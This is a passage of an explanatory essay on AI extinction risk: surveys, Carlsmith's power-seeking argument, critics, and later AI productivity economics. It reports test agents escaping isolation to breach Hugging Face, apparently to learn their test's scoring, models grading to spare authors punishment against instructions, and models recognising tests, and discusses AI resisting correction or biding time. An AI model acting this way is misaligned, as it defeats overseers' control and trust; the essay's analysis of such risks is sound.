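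AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the version without a time limit. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean rose by only about two points in a year, so the median's rise from 5% to 10% does not show that researchers' fear doubled. People like to answer in round numbers, and when many of them say either 5% or 10%, a modest shift is enough to move the median from one to the other.

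In both rounds, most people invited did not reply; in 2024 only about 10% did. Critics say that worried researchers are more likely to answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Selection can distort such results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. But AI Impacts has a good answer for its own median. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines, and they had no strong motive to take part.

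The same finding raises another worry, that 5% may be what researchers say when they have barely considered the question. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which eases that worry a little. Still, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. The survey also misses many of the people closest to the most capable models. AI Impacts draws its names from venues where frontier developers publish less than they used to, and it thinks employees of those companies are under-represented.

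A researcher's estimate does not show which policy he favours. In the 2024 round, 34% said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress, and 29% said the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved, but the newer question was specifically about frontier development, so the two results do not establish a trend.

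### What forecasters answer

Building AI and forecasting are different skills. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament that included both AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then debated and revised their estimates. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. The method has worked for some questions about Covid-19 policy, but it cannot detect an error that all participants share.

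Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The Irish Times reports that the superforecasters put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%, more than five times their figure for extinction. They evidently think such a catastrophe would usually leave survivors.

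| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Period | Median | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | Mean 14.4% |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Same | No limit | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | No limit | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
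| Superforecasters in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Upper quartile 1% |

The tournament's figures cover about 78 years. Spread evenly over that period, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade. Hubinger's 10% is about 200 times as high, though comparing the original figures directly gives a ratio of only 26.

Months of argument did not bring the groups together. The organisers offered money for persuading others but reported that few people changed their minds. In a follow-up study, they found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, which would explain why facts about AI changed so few minds.

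Narayanan and Kapoor say that if one must trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, since domain experts have tended to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later compared the tournament's shorter-range predictions with events, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that the superforecasters were further off. They were not necessarily as wrong about extinction, because a person can misjudge how soon machines will win mathematics medals and still be right that humans would keep control of them. However, anyone whose low estimate rested on powerful AI being many decades away has good reason to revise it.

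### What the public answers

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. The question offered no percentages to choose from, so "somewhat likely" might have meant 60% to one person and 5% to another who found 5% alarming.

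The probability people give for extinction can depend heavily on how they are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute showed some members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who were asked in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million, and AI would go from being one of the world's gravest problems to a negligible one.

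AI Impacts argues that the researchers it surveyed are unlikely to have meant a tiny probability when they answered 5%. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and rounding is an even less likely explanation for the many answers of 10%, 25% and 50%. Grace knew of only one experiment that had shown the effect, and the lower answers might be the distorted ones, since an example about lightning prompts people to think of very small numbers. For the public, though, the experiment is a strong reason not to use poll percentages as estimates of the risk. Many people seem to have no settled number in mind before they are asked, so their answers depend largely on the examples and the answer format.

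## Whether the risk is overstated

Surveys measure how worried people are, but not whether the worry is justified. That depends on an argument with four parts. First, somebody builds very capable AI systems that pursue goals. Second, those goals are not reliably the ones the developers intended. Third, the systems gain power that people cannot take back. Fourth, everyone dies, not just a large number of people. Showing that any one of these is very unlikely would lower the whole risk, and the critics who answered the September posts disputed different parts.

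The best-known statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As the title suggests, they are close to certain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate is more useful for weighing the risk, because he gave each step of the argument its own probability. Readers who disagree can see which steps they dispute and substitute their own numbers.

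### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

Carlsmith's main idea is that power helps with almost any goal. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually get more done if it has more money and computers and nobody switches it off. A system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist people who want to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it.

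He then asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
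| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. He asked readers to treat this number as very tentative. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

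Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a misleadingly low estimate. People are reluctant to give 95% or 99% to anything controversial, so each extra step tends to lower the estimate. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps ends up at 26%. If she splits the same story into twelve steps and still gives each one 80%, she gets 7%, although the risk is the same. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

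A subtler problem is that the steps tend to happen together. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The true chance that all four happen is about 33%, because they usually all happen if AI is hard to control. Conditional probabilities solve this in principle, since the first step happening would mean that AI is probably hard to control, which should raise the estimates for the other three. Carlsmith raised some of his later figures for this reason, but he conceded that people find it difficult to imagine an earlier step as true and adjust fully.

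The product also omits disasters that lead to the same outcome in other ways. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit one of his steps, and he left out people using AI as a weapon.

As a check, he redid the calculation with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%. He admitted that this proved little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Shorter arguments can also err in the opposite direction, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He also had two reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high: most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. The objection to multiplying is therefore a good reason to distrust the 5% estimate, but it doesn't provide a better one.

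### Whether anyone can build such a system

Cal Newport rejects the first step of the argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He thinks many key innovations are missing, and that scaling up large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't produce them. Developers hope to get the missing ideas from recursive self-improvement, which Newport calls a story that Silicon Valley futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

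Newport describes an AI agent as an old-fashioned computer program that sends an LLM a description of its goal and situation and requests a next step. The program carries out that step, records what happened and repeats the process. All the ideas come from the LLM, and Newport thinks its abilities are more uneven and limited than developers imply in their press releases. He therefore does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent "on their own".

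The loop does add something, because an agent can try an idea, see it fail and try another, which lets it solve problems that the LLM would get wrong at first. The pace of progress in 2026 also makes it harder to be confident about what LLMs can't do. One of Newport's readers pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% around its release in March and 62.7% in September under its standard conditions. The September model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own features for managing its context. Another reader replied that benchmarks are self-contained checks and don't measure raw intelligence. That is fair, and a puzzle score doesn't show that a model could run a military campaign. But somebody who said in March that LLMs were a long way from solving these puzzles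 would have been wrong by September, and Newport doesn't name a missing innovation that would make his own claim safer.

LeCun also thinks that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. But his company is working on a different kind of AI, and if he succeeded, he would supply the innovation that Newport says is missing. Doubts about LLMs are a good reason to expect superintelligence later than Hubinger does, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build it by 2070, the date Carlsmith used, or at all.

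Other critics think the idea of such capable AI is itself confused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Philip Ball, a science writer, makes a similar complaint in Prospect about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in every kind of ability. He says that developers count only abilities that are measurable and commercially useful, and leave out others such as empathy. Ball may well be right that this is a poor account of the human mind, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that account. A system that was very good at research, strategy and persuasion could be dangerous even if it had no empathy or consciousness.

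Ball and Newport point out that some of AI's most impressive successes come from specialised systems, such as the one that predicts protein shapes. Carlsmith allowed for this. He gave a 20% chance that incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work, leaving few people in need of systems that plan. That now looks unlikely. Newport himself says that millions of software developers use LLM-powered agents every day, and frontier developers are competing to make agents that work for longer without help. Someone who was certain of Carlsmith's first two steps and kept his other four figures would get 9.9% instead of 5.1%.

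Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. He disagrees with Coxon about timing and about what happens afterwards. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do "anytime soon", but that the thread was a plausible account of how people at the two companies think. In his full title, Marcus denies that extinction will happen by 2030, which is easier to dispute than extinction within Hubinger's ten years, and easier still than within Carlsmith's fifty.

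### Whether its goals would be the wrong ones

Since developers can only nudge an LLM towards good behaviour on the tasks they can measure, they have to hope that whatever drives the behaviour will carry over to new situations. Carlsmith expected this to make full alignment very difficult, because many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. But he gave this step only 40%, because a system doesn't need perfect goals if it behaves acceptably in the situations it meets, and training that penalises every visible attempt to gain power might help a lot.

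Greater intelligence would not fix a wrong goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing. Even if it learns exactly what humans mean by "good", it doesn't conclude that it should try to win, or to relieve poverty.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want anything. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in a 2019 article that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Carlsmith would reply that a system needs no such urge. It only has to plan toward some objective and notice that more power would help. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims. A system could have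 the wrong goal but no reason to seek power, for instance if it only cared about finishing a task this afternoon. This possibility is probably the best reason to hope that LeCun is right, but it gets weaker as companies train agents for tasks that last days or weeks.

The reviewer at Changing Lanes later added some evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to the author being "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When Anthropic told models with no memory of the earlier exercise that a positive grade would bring the punishment, positive grades fell to 3%. The models were apparently grading to protect the author instead of judging the work. Whether this was a preference or an imitation of kind people in the training text, the models consistently did something other than what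 they had been told to do, though sparing someone a punishment is very different from seizing power.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is more serious evidence. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

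Newport blames the experimenters, saying that OpenAI took an ordinary technology, gave it dangerous tools, removed its restrictions and let it run with poor barriers, hoping for a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. Everyday coding agents, by contrast, have an excellent record. OpenAI recently checked tens of millions of their interactions and found no severe incidents.

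Newport is right that the set-up mattered a great deal, and the clean record of coding agents is good news. But OpenAI had asked its agents to hack the targets in a test, not to attack another company. They adopted the aim of gaining access to Hugging Face on their own, because it seemed useful for another goal. Carlsmith predicted this pattern, though here it occurred on a small scale and served a modest goal. The incident makes it hard to maintain that AI agents will only do what people ask, but it does not show that they have lasting goals of their own or that developers could not train the behaviour out of them.

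Marcus, who thinks talk of extinction has done harm, says that none of the safety work funded by people who believe in the risk has produced a proven solution to the core problem. He means this as a criticism of those people, but it also supports their claim that the problem is unsolved.

### Whether people could take back control

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that humans will stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into applications and getting people to adopt those applications. Each happens at its own speed, and they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades. During that time, they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They therefore favour different policies from people who expect humans to lose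 control, because they think society could handle accidents, misuse and misalignment as these problems came up.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, or that control will be enough without alignment.

Part of the disagreement depends on where a dangerous system would be working. A hospital may take fifteen years to change how it uses software, but a developer that uses its own model for research, as Anthropic does, has no such delay. If AI improves itself inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold it back. But a system could take control of power stations, factories or armies more easily once people have connected AI to them, so slow adoption would leave it with less to seize. Narayanan and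 Kapoor's argument is therefore a better reason to expect that AI would be slow to gain control of the physical world than to expect that its abilities will grow slowly.

Carlsmith put only a 40% chance on a trillion dollars of damage leading to a permanent loss of human power. A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and far less than Covid-19 cost the United States. Before anything that bad happened, he expected a series of smaller failures, each giving people a reason to act. Companies would recall products, legislators would pass laws and governments might sign treaties. People have held back from technologies before, slowing the growth of nuclear power in several countries after accidents and refraining from cloning humans.

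The response to the Hugging Face attack fits this hope fairly well. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, then paused part of its training for two weeks. The agents evidently could not hide what they had done, and METR was able to examine the messages they had exchanged. But the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI only found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A week might be too long with a system that could copy itself to other computers and keep working.

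The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The report came out in February, before the July attack, in which agents evaded their isolation and gained access to a real company's systems but showed little sign of the other abilities. The conclusion about present systems probably still holds, but AI is closer to having at least two of the abilities it would need than it seemed in February.

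Carlsmith describes several ways correction could fail. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have months instead of decades to learn from mistakes. If safer systems cost more or perform worse, careful companies will fall behind careless ones. Newport's advice to stop building the most dangerous kind of agent would work only if everyone followed it. The most troubling possibility is a system that behaves well because it calculates that it isn't yet strong enough to do otherwise. Such a system could pass every test and cause no incidents for years after its release.

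*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that no evidence could count against the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, since critics have told them that their own work will destroy the world, but their objection has some merit. If bad behaviour is taken to show that AI is dangerous and good behaviour that it is biding its time, no behaviour can show that it is safe. The theory can still be partly tested, because a system that was biding its time would have to plan for it. Researchers can look for such plans in its written reasoning or internal workings, or offer it what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave. If increasingly capable models kept passing such tests, worried people ought to become less worried, provided there was also evidence that the models could not tell they were being tested. Anthropic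 told investors that models recognising tests is already a problem.

### Whether everyone would die

Carlsmith's 5% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive, not of extinction. Estimating the chance of extinction means replacing the last factor in his calculation, 95%, with the chance that everybody dies after humanity loses power. The product falls to 2.7% if that chance is 50%, and to about 0.5% if it is 10%.

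Marcus's main objection is that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human. He says he has never seen anyone in Yudkowsky and Soares's camp do so with any sophistication, and he calls this part of their book weak and unconvincing. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

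In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could use nuclear war, pandemics or climate change to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. Humans are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them and they live nearly everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000. The team did not expect even an all-out nuclear war to kill everyone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers thought a pandemic was the more serious threat, and judged extinction by AI possible but extremely difficult.

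Vermeer concluded that AI could not cause human extinction by accident. An AI system would need to aim for extinction and control the physical systems that could cause it. It would also have to persuade or deceive people for long enough to finish, and then survive without humans to maintain it. Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and as long as people provide them, an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working.

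Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people have lost control, the AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If it governed the world, it could also make people do the work, as human governments have done in past genocides. On this view, Vermeer's team studied the hard case, in which an AI attacks a world that can still defend itself. Most of the obstacles Vermeer lists would already be gone if humans had permanently lost power.

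Vermeer's claim that an AI would have to aim at extinction is also doubtful. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, by clearing the land they lived on. Carlsmith likewise says that an AI might be indifferent to the food, water, air or climate that people need. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI kills everyone by 2030 because humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

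Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, disputes that scenario on physical grounds. A physicist who also writes science fiction, he always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans at nearly everything. But he complains that people who predict extinction write tens of thousands of words about computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs about how everyone dies. He says they tend to treat the world like a chess game, in which the cleverer player always wins and nobody needs to know how. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build an economy of machines takes a long time, however clever the planner is, and that secretly preparing a simultaneous attack in every country would be close to impossible.

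Kaveh's objection is strong against a date of 2030 and fairly strong against Hubinger's 2036. It is much weaker against the Observatory's scenario, in which the AI could wait for the material to arrive and would not need to hide. If both arguments are right, it is considerably less likely that everyone will be dead in ten years than that people will have lost control by then. That difference is enormous for the people alive in 2036, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to build the system, because in either case the chance to prevent extinction would be gone.

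No evidence from 2026 bears directly on whether a powerful AI would leave survivors. The Hugging Face attack and the grading experiment are some evidence of what AI systems do when their instructions and their apparent aims conflict, and benchmark scores are some evidence of their abilities, but none of this helps in estimating the chance that anyone would survive. Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from.

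Ball (2026) makes this point most strongly, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked why Coxon and Hubinger should know, and that most assumed the people who make a technology must understand its dangers best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow". Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. His view has some historical support. Several of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines that could think like humans within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

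Ball is right about extinction, but his objection should not apply equally to every step. Hubinger studies how training shapes what models do, so his statement that nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligence is expert testimony. But his estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies also depends on how diseases spread, how armies respond and how long a power grid runs without engineers, and he is an amateur in those subjects. Vermeer's team came closer to having the right expertise. They started from the hypothesis that AI could not wipe out humanity and were unable to prove it.

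## How large the benefits are, and which systems they come from

The critics' argument also assumes that AI's benefits are modest, and the best-known estimate supports that assumption. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by a total of about 0.66% over ten years, an average of less than 0.07% a year.

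Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024, estimated what AI tools much like those of 2024 would do within ten years. His expertise is a reason to take his figure seriously, but it doesn't cover the effects of superintelligence.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in the economics of growth. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average fall in their cost. If haircuts were 1% of the economy, a machine that halved their cost would raise productivity by about 0.5%, regardless of how advanced the machine was.

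The calculation has four steps:

1. About 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value, are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do them or make them much faster.
2. Within ten years, companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks. 23% of 20% is 4.6% of the economy.
3. In those tasks, AI reduces labour costs by 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.
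4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

An earlier draft used a slightly larger cost saving and arrived at 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected AI to help less with work that depends on context and has no obvious right answer, which lowered his estimate to about 0.53%.

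The weakest input is the 23% figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. It comes from a 2024 computer vision study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which examined when a company would save money by automating a visual task such as inspecting goods. Computer vision systems often have to be built for one purpose, but a company can rent a language model by the month and use it for many jobs, so the share could be much higher than 23%. If it were 100%, the gain would be 2.9%.

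The other two inputs are also dated. The 20% rests on judgements of what language models could do in 2023, and the 27% is an average from two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Doubling all three of Acemoglu's inputs would make the ten-year gain eight times as large, or 5.3%. That would add about half a percentage point to growth each year, which would be valuable but not transformative.

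Economists who use the same method with other inputs get higher figures. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that definition, the group found that 40% of labour income was exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's share. Changing only that share in his formula to 40% gives 1.3%. The group itself projects about 1.5% by 2035.

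In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put more recent findings into Acemoglu's formula and estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median comes to about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's result. They also estimated that if AI did as much for productivity as electricity or computers once did, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Economists disagree about how many tasks AI can usefully do, not about the formula, and the answer changes as AI improves.

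### New products, new science and faster growth

Acemoglu's formula counts existing tasks that become cheaper, but not things that nobody could do before, such as designing a drug for a disease that had no treatment. The strongest complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that he claims to assess AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. That is a fair criticism of his paper's title and the headlines, since the 0.66% figure measures one kind of benefit. Acemoglu's defence is that his estimate covers only ten years. A drug that AI helped to discover this year would still need years of trials, so even a great advance in science might add little to output by the mid-2030s. He also warned that some of AI's new products, such as software for manipulating people online, would add to GDP while making people worse off.

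The ten-year defence is weaker if AI speeds up research in general. Making tasks cheaper raises output once, while faster invention raises its growth rate. Developers' forecasts depend on faster invention. According to *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic's column in The Korea Times, Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to between 10% and 15%, and Musk expects AI to double it to more than 4% next year. An economy growing at 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. At 10% it would be 2.6 times its original size, and at 15% about four times.

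No plausible inputs would make Acemoglu's formula produce such a result. If AI could help with 40% of the economy, and companies found it profitable to use throughout that part and halved their costs there, the one-time gain would be 20%. Amodei's forecast requires AI that does nearly all kinds of work, including the research that leads to better technology, and he describes such a system. He and Acemoglu can both be right, because Acemoglu's calculation does not cover the "powerful AI" that Amodei expects.

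The columnist calls the developers' forecasts an illusion. He thinks AI will barely affect childcare, construction, hospitality and other work that makes up much of a rich country's economy. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the British and American economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output "by only 20 percent". Data centres could also push up energy prices, and a crash in AI shares could cause a recession.

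His arithmetic is less gloomy than it sounds, since a 20% gain is thirty times Acemoglu's estimate and, spread over ten years, would nearly double American growth. His arithmetic is also hard to reconcile with his remark that up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation. If that many jobs could be automated, AI would affect far more than a fifth of the economy. But he is right that a few slow sectors can hold back the rest. As the other sectors get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever AI cannot do, so total growth comes to depend on the sectors that provide it. Growth of 10% or more would therefore require AI that can also build houses and look after the elderly, which means capable robots in large numbers. No country at the technological frontier has ever sustained such growth, and nobody has evidence that AI could cause it, only arguments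 that a sufficiently capable system would.

### What studies of programmers found

Forecasts can at least be compared with what AI has done so far. Most of the detailed evidence is about programmers, because they took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned each job to be done with or without AI. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but jobs took 19% longer with AI.

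The trial had so few people that the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The projects were also large and old, with strict standards, and their maintainers had a knowledge of them that no AI could match. Even so, the trial is good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, so the experts did no better than the programmers.

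METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. According to METR (2026), the ten programmers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals still include a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Some would not join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back certain jobs. One said they avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty by hand. The jobs where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

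Measures that avoid this problem tend to have others. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its own staff completed jobs between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with a coding agent. The researcher who did the analysis considered this an upper limit on the real gain, because people use agents for work that suits agents and start jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was able to examine published work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

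#### More code, but fewer extra products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that colleagues check before accepting. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, going back to January 2024. By April 2026, developers active in a given month averaged 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the average of 21.2 before the announcement.

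Other things had also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI accounted for a rise of about 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though those methods probably attribute some of AI's effect to other changes over time. The company paid for unlimited use of AI and encouraged it, so its results are likely to be better than an average firm would get.

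A rise to 1.46 times as many pull requests means that each one took about 32% less of a developer's time, which is close to the 27% cost saving that Acemoglu assumed. If a pull request is still worth what it used to be, his figure has held up better than one might expect after two years of rapid progress. In the study by He and colleagues, there was no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect might have been zero. The weaker result for older projects fits METR's first trial, which also used old projects and found that AI slowed developers down.

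The company's reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests checked by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality had not obviously collapsed, but that measure would miss many faults.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether the extra code led to more finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) than they would have otherwise. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished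 versions of their software. Demirer told MIT Sloan that programmers were reporting a day's work done in minutes, and those reports could be accurate even though releases rose much less than commits.

The likely explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. They got 0.25, which means not easily. To see what this implies, let *A* be the amount of code AI supplies, let *H* be the human work needed to turn it into a product, and give them equal weight:

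*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

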